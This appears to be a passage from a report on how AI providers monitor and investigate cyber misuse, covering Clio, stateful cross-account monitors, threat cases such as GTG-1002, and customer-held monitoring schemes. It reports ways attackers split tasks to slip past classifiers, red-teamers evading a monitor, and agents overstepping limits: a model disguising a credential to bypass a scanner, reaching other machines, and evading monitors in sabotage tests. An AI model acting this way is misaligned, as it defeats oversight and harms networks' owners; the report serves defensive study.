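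An attacker can spread such questions over one long conversation, several conversations or several accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also mentions people who repeatedly probe the safeguards or disguise an attack as routine research.

In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty targets. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), the attackers used a separate program to split the operation into small tasks that looked defensive, such as mapping a system or checking that credentials worked, and Anthropic uncovered the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

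A classifier that scores one exchange at a time can't make these connections, however accurate it is, because the rest of the evidence is outside that exchange. In offline monitoring, the provider looks for connections in stored activity after the model has answered.

### From stored activity to a ranked list

Suppose the ransomware criminal prepares his attack on the hospitals with three accounts. He uses one to study the file-transfer flaw, one to ask about remote access and one to ask about security tools. A provider might find him as follows:

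1. Software collects each account's sessions and looks for accounts that share a payment card, an internet address or unusual wording. The criminal paid for all three accounts with one card.
2. A language model summarises each session in a few sentences, recording what the user wanted and what the model did.
3. Software groups similar summaries, which can connect accounts that share no card or address.
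4. A classifier or language model scores each account or group for risk.
5. The provider compares the accounts with threat intelligence, such as internet addresses that investigators have linked to ransomware gangs.
6. Human reviewers receive the highest-scoring cases, because they have time to read only a small fraction of the traffic.

Linking accounts can produce false leads. Everyone in the hospital's security team may share an internet address and a company card, and they may all ask about the same flaw in the same week. Those facts alone make the team look much like a group of criminals working together.

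Threat intelligence can help separate the two, but the provider has to distinguish between an address an account connects from and one that appears in a prompt. Someone investigating a ransomware attack may repeatedly paste the gang's addresses into the model. Attackers can also rent new servers that are not yet on any threat intelligence list.

The criminal could avoid much of this by opening his three accounts with three different companies, none of which would hold all the evidence. In its April plan, OpenAI proposed that AI companies use an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum to share abuse patterns and details of attackers' infrastructure and tactics more quickly.

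### Clio and hierarchical summarisation

Anthropic published an early version of the grouping step in 2024. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read millions of conversations.

Clio first uses a language model to describe each conversation, for example by its topic. It converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. K-means, a standard method, then sorts the embeddings into groups, and a language model gives each group a title and a summary. Analysts can browse the groups on a map and look for anything suspicious.

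In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, so a provider could afford to use it on a lot of traffic.

For general research, Clio discards groups with too few accounts and removes summaries that contain private information. Anthropic turns off these protections when it uses Clio for safety work, so a few authorised staff can trace a suspicious group back to individual accounts.

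Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it can connect some requests that a search for identical wording would miss. In one case, it found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio also found accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

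Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues looked for groups of conversations that the classifiers flagged often but a language model rated harmless. These included several groups of programming questions related to security or networking, so security workers were already getting false positives in 2024.

Clio works best on behaviour that many conversations share. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, so it could easily miss one careful criminal attacking one hospital. They also say it cannot definitively determine a user's intentions, and that Anthropic did not automatically penalise accounts based on Clio's groups alone.

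Anthropic's second method, hierarchical summarisation, examines one user's activity in more depth. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, explains how Anthropic used it after October 2024, when Claude became able to operate a computer. A single request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site, but thousands might come from a click farm, a fraud that makes advertisers pay for fake clicks.

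The system first summarizes each prompt and answer, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single request to a language model, which writes a report on the user's overall activity, rates the potential harm and cites the most relevant interactions. If a reviewer agrees that the report looks worrying, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other prompts.

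The model also has instructions to flag harmful activity that is not on its list. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not include.

Anthropic's reviewers rated 96% of the summaries of individual interactions accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. These figures don't measure how many criminals the system catches. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour the system had found was a small amount of advertising spam, so there was little evidence of how it would perform against skilled attackers. In 2025, Sumers and colleagues said that Anthropic was extending the method to cybersecurity.

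### How a risk rating affects later requests

OpenAI similarly said that it "focuses on patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", according to BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*. It acknowledged that translating text, modifying code or building a website could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

The results can affect what the model does next. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and the monitoring systems examine more context for those accounts. OpenAI also says it made its safeguards better at handling context from several conversations.

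This is a sensible way to focus on suspicious accounts, but it makes a mistaken rating more harmful. If OpenAI wrongly rates the hospital's analyst as high risk, she may get refusals on many later requests, including some that would have been allowed on another account.

### Monitors that keep a running score

Offline monitoring may find an attack only after it is over. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier activity and updates its assessment with each new request, so it can intervene during the attack.

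Brown and colleagues built a stateful monitor that works across accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into an embedding and adds it to the closest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough. If the request is suspicious, or if the scores of the most suspicious requests in its group add up to a high enough total, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

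Comparing a request with the groups takes much less computation than comparing it with every past conversation. For about 99% of requests, the system added a negligible delay.

The researchers tested it on attacks in which a controlling program split hard security exercises among several agents, each with a separate conversation. An ordinary monitor caught only about 20% of these attacks at modest false-positive rates, though it caught nearly all attacks split within a single conversation. The researchers then hid the attacks among harmless conversations. The table shows how many attacks each monitor caught and how many harmless conversations it interrupted.

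| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor was clearly better and also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But the false-positive rates are high for a commercial service. Even at 1.47%, the monitor would interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Attacks are probably much rarer in real traffic than in this test, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as the researchers added more harmless conversations.

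The test also leaves out the hardest cases for a provider, where security work is authorised. The harmless traffic came from ordinary coding and web tasks, and the monitor's rules prohibited the security exercises outright, so the results don't show how often the monitor would interrupt an authorised penetration test.

Six testers who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to get past it. They found that describing related tasks in different terms could spread an attack across several groups and delay detection, so the researchers changed the monitor to check related groups together. The monitor was unexpectedly good at catching ordinary jailbreaks because the testers reused variations of the same prompt, even after switching accounts. Brown and colleagues still caution that a determined attacker can hide evidence and complete part of the task.

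A monitor needs more than a longer history to detect misuse spread over time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) cites an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

Pramod and colleagues also tested whether monitors flag an attack at the right time. Part of their benchmark uses 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from DecomposedHarm, a 2025 dataset, each split into a series of requests that look innocent. A language model played the agent and simulated its tools.

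In one example, the agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The researchers count a flag as timely if it comes between messages 25 and 68. An earlier flag would interrupt the agent before it had committed to any harm, and after message 68 the data cannot be recovered.

Their best type of monitor gave a randomly chosen harmful record a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time. But all 17 monitors they tested were poor at flagging the split-up attacks within the right period. A monitor could therefore be good at identifying attacks afterwards but bad at stopping them. The researchers also allowed the monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless records, which would be far too many for a busy service.

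The amount of computation a monitor needs depends partly on how much it rereads. One design in the benchmark rereads the whole conversation after each message. Over 70 messages of equal length, it would process the equivalent of 2,485 messages, about 35 times as much as a monitor that reads each message once. A provider can reduce this by storing some of the earlier computation or by keeping a short summary instead of the full text.

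### How weak signals add up

A running score has to combine signals that prove little on their own. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, so the odds of misuse are 1 to 9,999. The provider looks for four signals:

- questions about a specific flaw;
- questions about remote access;
- questions about avoiding security tools;
- long bursts of automated activity.

Each signal is ten times as likely on an attacker's account as on a legitimate one. Suppose also that the signals are independent, which means that among attackers, and among legitimate users, having one signal does not make another more likely. The provider can then multiply the odds by ten for each signal:

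| Signals found | Odds of misuse | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 10 to 9,999 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 to 9,999 | 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 9,999 | 9% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 9,999 | 50% |

Together, the four weak signals have raised the chance of misuse from very low to 50%. That would justify a review, though half of the accounts with all four signals would still be innocent.

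Suppose one of 10,000 accounts belongs to an attacker who shows all four signals, and each signal also appears in one in ten legitimate users. If the signals are independent, about one legitimate user in 10,000 will show all four by chance, so the provider flags about two accounts, including the attacker's. This calculation is badly wrong for penetration testers.

Now suppose that 20 of the legitimate accounts belong to penetration testers. Their work involves all four activities, so all 20 accounts show all four signals. Each signal can still appear on about one legitimate account in ten, so the ratios for the individual signals barely change. But the provider now flags about 22 accounts, and only one belongs to the attacker. The true probability that a flagged account is being misused is under 5%, while the provider's formula still gives 50%.

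The mistake was to treat the four signals as independent, when someone doing a penetration test would produce all of them. Adding a fifth signal, such as a working exploit, would not help much, because testers write exploits too.

The provider needs evidence that distinguishes testers from attackers, and the most useful kind is evidence of authorisation. Suppose 19 of the 20 testers can supply confirmation from the target's verified owner, naming the systems and the dates of the test, and the attacker cannot. Only three of the 22 flagged accounts then lack an explanation, and one of them is the attacker's. The provider's chance of picking out the attacker has risen from one in 22 to one in three, without reading any more prompts.

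The other two accounts are still innocent, so missing paperwork does not prove misuse. The confirmation has to come from someone the provider can verify, and it has to cover the system under test. Verifying that the analyst works for the hospital would not show that the analyst had permission to attack a bank.

### When an agent goes beyond its instructions

In a long task, the model may do something harmful that its user never wanted. For example, the analyst might tell an agent to test the file-transfer server and leave it running overnight. If the agent finds a password in a configuration file and uses it to log in to the patient database, it has gone beyond its instructions, even though she has not misused the model.

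An agent may log in to a database that an analyst did not include in a security test. A monitor cannot detect this from the login alone, because the same login would have been acceptable if the analyst had included the database. It has to compare the agent's actions with her original instructions, which may be hundreds of steps earlier.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model the company was using internally. When a security scanner stopped the model from using a credential, the model disguised the credential so the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI argued that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

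AI companies have also had more serious failures in 2026, when agents that they were testing broke into outside organisations' systems.

OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alert was a false alarm.

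OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, but gives no detection rate. It judged all the missed actions to be low-severity. In one case, the model connected without a good reason to other machines assigned to the same user, and tried but failed to connect to some belonging to other employees. In another, it tried to end every process it had permission to stop, because some of them had frozen. A hospital might consider either action more severe on its own network.

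OpenAI now runs a related monitor for customers who use Astra. According to *Path to Astra*, classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. The sequences that OpenAI has described as problems include:

- continuing to act after the user has said to stop;
- retrying a blocked action or finding a way around the block;
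- looking for access outside the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent is supposed to work;
- publishing results somewhere the user did not authorise.

In ChatGPT and Codex, the monitor may pause the agent until the user reviews an action. In the API, the task stops, so an analyst running a test overnight might find in the morning that it ended after an hour. OpenAI warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including security work and long-running tasks.

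Asking the user to approve an action makes sense when the agent may have exceeded its instructions, since the user knows what they wanted, but much less when the user may be an attacker, who would approve it anyway. A provider therefore needs to know which problem it faces before choosing a response.

The harmful instruction can also come from a third party. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Pramod and colleagues included 2,828 records based on such attacks. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored harmful records above harmless ones about 99% of the time. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation did so only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence for monitoring an agent's actions as well as people's requests.

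The time available for a timely response was also very short, typically only two messages in the injection attacks. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal systems passes suspicious activity to automated investigators and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. An agent could finish the damage long before then, which is a good reason for the customer-facing monitor to stop activity automatically.

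Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, but this evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tests. The tests were deliberately adversarial, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Still, a monitor that relies heavily on a model's stated reasoning could miss cases where the model leaves out its real purpose.

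OpenAI applies the monitor to all of its customers' Astra sessions that involve tools, and says that this takes significant computing power. Monitoring only accounts that already look suspicious would take less, but it would miss the analyst's overnight test, because nothing about her account would suggest that the agent was about to open the patient database.

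## Investigating alerts and acting on confirmed misuse

Monitoring gives a provider a list of suspicious accounts, some of which will belong to people like the hospital's analyst. Investigators have to work out who each user was, what they were doing and whether they harmed anyone. They can learn only part of this from the provider's records, because much of an attack happens on other people's computers.

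Suppose the analyst's account and the ransomware criminal's three accounts reach the top of the list on the same morning. The table shows what the investigators would need at each step.

| Step | Evidence needed | What the provider usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| **Triage** | A risk score, the likely target, signs that an attack is still going on | Why the user wants the help |
| **Human review** | Conversations and tool results, checked for an innocent explanation | Contracts, phone calls and work done with other tools |
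| **Attribution** | Login addresses, payments, names and habits, compared with outside records | Who was at the keyboard |
| **Account action** | A breach of the rules and a reliable link to the account | The same person's accounts with other companies |
| **Telling victims** | The target's identity and signs of a real intrusion | Whether the attacker is still in the network |
| **Referral to authorities** | A preserved record and a legal basis for sharing it | What the authorities already know |
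| **Changing the detectors** | What earlier checks missed, and similar legitimate work to test against | Attacks that nobody has found |

### Choosing which alerts to investigate first

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account could get up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill, links to known attackers and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and the interface could help, and up to 30 for actual or possible harm.

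A provider could use a score like this to order its queue, which would work better than counting the attack techniques on each account. GTG-1002, the espionage group whose campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, scored the maximum of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk users each used. According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out because it built software that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another.

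Using the model to move from one compromised machine to others was the clearest single marker of a high score. The 54 users who did this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. But penetration testers also do this, and Anthropic had already banned all 832 accounts in the study. The study therefore shows how to rank confirmed offenders, but not whether the score could distinguish them from testers.

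A reviewer has to read the activity and look for an innocent explanation. A security analyst testing a hospital's servers might have a test plan that names them, while a criminal attacking the same servers might ask the model to draft a ransom demand. If the record is inconclusive, the provider can ask the customer for proof of permission, though this also warns a criminal that the provider is watching.

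Logs are better evidence of what a user tried to do than of what they achieved. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a company that ran about a thousand fake social media accounts for political campaigns in Malaysia. On its own dashboard, the company credited the network with millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify that figure.

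### Working out who is responsible

A provider can ban an account without knowing who owns it. In one case from the September report, Anthropic banned a user in China who was working on a naval weapons system, although it could not link the user to a specific organisation.

Naming a government as responsible takes much more evidence. Anthropic linked another group, GTG-20006, to Russian espionage based on a Russian-speaking operator's online handle, the group's methods and targets, and public reporting about a known group called Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic says that AI lets a lone criminal run the kind of campaign that used to need a team, so an attack's sophistication is no longer good evidence that a state was behind it.

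Account data can also point to the wrong person. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist broke into the systems of European political parties and related organisations, running the campaign for a month using only stolen API keys. According to Anthropic, the attacker switched between keys to blend the malicious requests in with the owners' normal traffic. An investigator who looked only at the account name would have blamed the owner of a stolen key. In such a case, the provider should cancel the key and tell its owner instead of banning the owner's account, which would only add to the damage.

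### GTG-1002

GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people it finds abusing AI. GTG-1002 is the group that split its 2025 campaign into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The deception worked for a while, but Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because it went on for so long. Anthropic did not say when the attack started, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group went undetected.

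The logs recorded thousands of requests at the peak, at several operations per second, far faster than a person could work. Claude also read much more data than it wrote. Anthropic concluded from this that Claude was analysing stolen information on its own, since it would have written much more if it had been explaining things to a person. The human operators approved the main decisions, such as whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

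The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic could not simply count the successes Claude recorded, because Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check Claude's results for the same reason.

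During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic says it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to sort through the data. Afterwards, the company improved its cyber classifiers and began work on a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

When a provider bans accounts one at a time, the first ban can warn the group that someone has noticed. But waiting until the investigators had found every account would have given the attackers more time inside their victims' networks. Anthropic chose to act early, which makes sense when break-ins are under way.

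The bans could not remove the attackers from networks they had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Those teams may never have used Claude, and only the victims could lock them out.

Some outside security researchers were sceptical. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses that other defenders can look for in their own logs.

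Outsiders cannot easily settle Tentler's doubts about the model's abilities. The 80–90% figure has a clearer weakness, because Anthropic could count what Claude did but could not see work the operators did without it. This makes the figure more reliable as a share of the activity Anthropic could observe than as a share of the whole operation.

Beaumont's criticism is stronger. The group mostly used common open-source tools, so a list of its software would have helped little, but internet addresses could have helped other companies check whether they were also targets. Anthropic also published no evidence for the link to the Chinese state. Anthropic's September 2026 report does provide indicators for many of its cases, including addresses that attackers used.

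### Cases that began with a block or a tip

GTG-1002's own activity led to its detection. Another investigation began in May 2026 with a single request, which a biology classifier blocked. The user wanted help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic could have closed the alert, since the request had already failed, but it investigated further because the work was planned for a military research institute.

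The investigators found that the request came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the US and used a zero data retention service to hide the content. This case concerned biology, but a blocked request for an exploit could lead investigators to a criminal network in the same way.

A competitor can also supply the first clue. OpenAI told Anthropic about a user who had returned to OpenAI's platform after an earlier ban. Anthropic then investigated and found an account producing political posts for Kenya in batches of 50, written to look like the opinions of ordinary people. Anthropic found no sign that the posts had reached a real audience.

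Journalists and researchers can find evidence that AI companies can't see. A tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates Russian influence, led Anthropic to an account producing material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The investigators had studied the station and independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic could add what the user had asked Claude to write, including contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia.

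In both cases, the tip came before Anthropic identified the account, so its monitoring may have missed the activity or ranked it too low for anyone to review it.

### Telling victims and the authorities

Suppose the criminal's logs show that he has logged in to the hospital's file-transfer server. A useful warning would give the hospital the time of the login, the IP address it came from and the account he used, so that its security team could search its own records. The hospital would then have to find out whether he was still in its systems. The provider should send the warning to a contact it has checked independently, because contact details the criminal supplied might lead back to him.

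An AI provider may have no direct connection to the victims of an attack. Anthropic investigated criminals it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one attack, they broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The software company would know whom to contact at each of those organisations, but an AI provider might not. However, the software company might have reasons to delay warning them, such as fear of lawsuits, so relying on it is risky.

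The same criminals used one company's stolen API key for about three weeks. That company was also a victim, and it might have noticed the theft from its bill or usage figures before Anthropic did. Anthropic said it worked with victims, government authorities and other companies to deal with the attacks, but it did not say how many victims it contacted or how quickly.

A provider also has to consider what it may legally disclose. If the US Stored Communications Act covers hosted models, section 2702 generally forbids a provider from voluntarily disclosing the content of customers' messages. The exceptions include protecting the provider's rights or property and responding to emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. A ransomware attack on a hospital could qualify as an emergency, but the theft of a shop's customer list probably would not. Under the same section, a provider may give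 other records, such as login addresses, to anyone outside government. Contracts and privacy law can restrict disclosure further.

### Sharing between companies, and the harm from a mistake

A single AI provider often sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which introduces its February threat report, notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages. In a fraud that Anthropic uncovered in April 2026, a company in China used Claude to hold conversations on more than 20 dating apps, another developer's model to suggest replies, and a third model to create pictures. Each request to Claude looked like ordinary role-play. Anthropic passed the details to the other AI developers, and to Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the apps.

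Companies have to share threat information quickly for it to be useful. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, using similar techniques each time. A warning after the first attack could have protected most of the other companies, but a monthly report would have come too late to help any of them. OpenAI has proposed a government-led hub where AI and cloud companies could share threat information in real time and agree on urgent fixes. The hub would operate alongside sharing through the Frontier Model Forum.

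Companies can share a lot about misuse without passing on users' conversations. Another provider can search its logs for an internet address used by a ransomware gang, or use a description of a jailbreak to test its model. Sharing a customer's name is more dangerous, because other companies may treat it as proof of guilt.

Suppose a provider shares the names of 100 suspected attackers and is right about 90 of them. If the provider and three other companies ban everyone on the list, ten innocent people lose access to four services. If one of them is a penetration tester, she may also lose her clients, and she may never learn which company made the original mistake. The provider can reduce this harm by stating how confident it is and by telling the other companies if its assessment changes. Recipients should also investigate themselves before acting, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's tip.

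Public accusations are even harder to take back. In its biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. It said it was not claiming they meant harm, and that naming them could endanger them. In a recent 30-day review of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

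Anthropic was less careful in an espionage case involving Chinese students. It gave the students' province and field of study, though not their names. It also named a security company where one of them had interned, without accusing the company of taking part. Details like these help outsiders assess the attribution, but they can cast suspicion on people and companies that had no role in the attack.

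### What a ban achieves

A determined user can open a new account after a ban. Anthropic reports that the operator of the biology platform was back within days and later changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes the return of an influence operation that probably came from Russia. Its operators used ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be meant for other companies' video models.

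Some providers respond to misuse by looking for the organisation behind the accounts. Anthropic says that it banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, was using to copy Claude's abilities, and that Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set of accounts. Banning accounts one at a time would not have kept up with these moves. Anthropic now tries to trace such activity to a single organisation and act against everything linked to it. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity.

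A ban also does not disable what the user has already built. A consultant used Claude to develop a surveillance platform designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on the customer's computers with a local model, so Anthropic could stop further help with the design but could not switch the platform off.

Bans can still be worthwhile because attackers lose time and money, and may make a mistake that reveals who they are when they start again. Attackers who move to a weaker model also get less help. When staff at the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable, the safeguards degraded the results so much that they gave up, according to Anthropic. They switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Fable's safeguards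 worked, but they left another company to deal with part of the problem.

To measure the effect of bans, a provider would need to know how many banned users return, how soon they return and what they achieve afterwards. It can count only the returns it detects, and it can't track anyone who moves to a competitor or an open-weight model.

### Why published cases cannot give a detection rate

Threat reports can't establish a provider's detection rate because they count only the attackers it caught, not those it missed. If Anthropic had caught the 832 accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues and missed another 168, its detection rate would be 83%, but if it had missed 8,320, the rate would be 9%.

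Published counts don't even include all the misuse that providers catch. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques, and Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable or new. These cases are useful for learning what attackers do, but the mix of activity in them may differ a lot from the mix in misuse as a whole.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium-risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the researchers acknowledge that part of the increase may have come from Anthropic getting better at finding dangerous accounts.

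In its September report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This could mean that the safeguards on those models worked, or that skilled attackers avoided detection.

Investigations can make this blind spot worse. Anthropic used patterns from the banned accounts to improve its classifiers and extend its activation probes. That should help it catch similar attackers, but a detector trained only on past cases may do little to catch attackers who work differently. The provider would then catch more familiar cases and could mistake this for progress against misuse in general.

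A provider could better estimate its detection rate by hiring testers to run realistic attacks on systems set up for the purpose, without warning the monitoring team, and counting how many of the attacks the team finds. The result would depend on how closely the testers resembled real attackers.

A provider could also compare the attacks it has caught with a list that someone else compiled. Suppose victims' investigators confirm 20 attacks that used the provider's model, and the provider had already caught five of them. That would suggest the provider detects about 25% of the attacks that victims notice. The provider would learn little about attacks that nobody noticed. The investigators would also first need evidence of which model the attackers used, and that evidence often exists only in the provider's logs.

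## Monitoring without giving provider staff the content

An investigator who can read a suspicious conversation has a fair chance of telling a penetration test from an attack. But the provider must then store its customers' secrets and let some of its staff see them. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) are meant to avoid this. In both, software searches stored conversations for patterns of misuse, the provider receives a short alert, and the customer's own staff read the text.

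OpenAI previewed PSP on 19 August 2026, when Anthropic still insisted on keeping text from its most capable models for 30 days. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, thought the two companies mainly disagreed about who should hold the evidence, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider only the alert. With EFS, announced on 1 September, Anthropic now also lets customers hold the evidence.

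Anthropic's customers had pushed for this. According to the company's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many regulated firms understood why it stored text but found the rule hard to accept. They objected to who did the review rather than to the review itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A bank that lets another company hold sensitive data may have to notify all its clients and change their contracts. Rules may also limit who can read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and the firms already employ people cleared to do so.

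### From prompt to alert in PSP

Suppose the hospital's analyst uses OpenAI's API under zero data retention (ZDR) with PSP. OpenAI describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. The model answers her prompt, and automated checks examine that exchange by itself.
2. The prompt and answer stay in storage that the hospital controls.
3. OpenAI's automated systems read related exchanges together and look for patterns.
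4. If they find one, the hospital gets a full alert. OpenAI gets only the category of activity and its severity.
5. OpenAI decides from that signal whether to act against the account. The hospital can investigate in its own records and, if it wants to appeal, send OpenAI some of the text.

In another version, OpenAI stores the encrypted text on its own servers. In August, the company said customers would control the keys and its staff would have no copy of them. OpenAI now calls this version Private Retention with PSP. According to OpenAI's developer documentation from November, the company can move a particular customer to this version by making a model ineligible for ZDR, after telling the customer in writing. OpenAI may then keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. Sampling reduces the amount of stored text but could weaken detection, because a monitor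 can't connect two requests if OpenAI kept only one.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to move a customer to a stricter arrangement, Safety Retention, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag, so the promise that nobody at OpenAI reads the text depends on which arrangement the customer has.

As with ZDR at Anthropic, these arrangements do not cover some features. OpenAI's Files service, for example, stores uploads until the customer deletes them or they expire.

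### From prompt to alert in EFS

With EFS, the analyst's prompts and the model's answers go to the hospital's own account with Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, and the system promptly deletes its temporary copies. The hospital holds the encryption keys, decides who can open the files and controls the log of who opened them. The hospital still has to keep the text for 30 days, as Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

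Software from Anthropic then searches the stored text. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service runs this software in occasional 15-minute scans. Anthropic says the analysis covers a "rolling window" of traffic, but in September it did not give the window's length. The length matters because an attacker can space out requests so that no two fall in the same window. A seven-day window, for example, would never contain two requests made ten days apart.

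When the software finds a pattern, it creates a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, this contains a category of harm, the case's status and the identification numbers of the flagged conversations, but no prompts or answers. The hospital can load the case into the software its security team already uses for alerts, find the conversations by their numbers, read them and report back to Anthropic.

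In September, Anthropic emphasised that flags would go directly to customers. According to Turow's later account, Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the related text. Without that alert, Anthropic would have to rely on customers to tell it about misuse that its real-time classifiers had missed.

In its September plan, Anthropic made customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review separate options, so a hospital that wants all the protections has to turn on all three.

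| | PSP | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| **Storage** | The customer's own storage under ZDR; OpenAI's servers under Private Retention | The customer's Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage |
| **Keys** | For text on OpenAI's servers, the customer, according to the August preview | The customer |
| **What software reads** | Related prompts and answers | A rolling window of prompts and answers |
| **What the provider receives** | Category and severity | An alert and monitoring metadata |
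| **Who reviews the text** | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| **How the provider can act** | Blocks single requests; can use the signal to decide on enforcement | Blocks single requests; asks the customer to report back on each case |
| **Customer costs** | Setting up storage and reviewing alerts; OpenAI's developer documentation lists no fee for PSP | No fee from Anthropic; cloud charges for storage, data transfers and key management; staff to review alerts |
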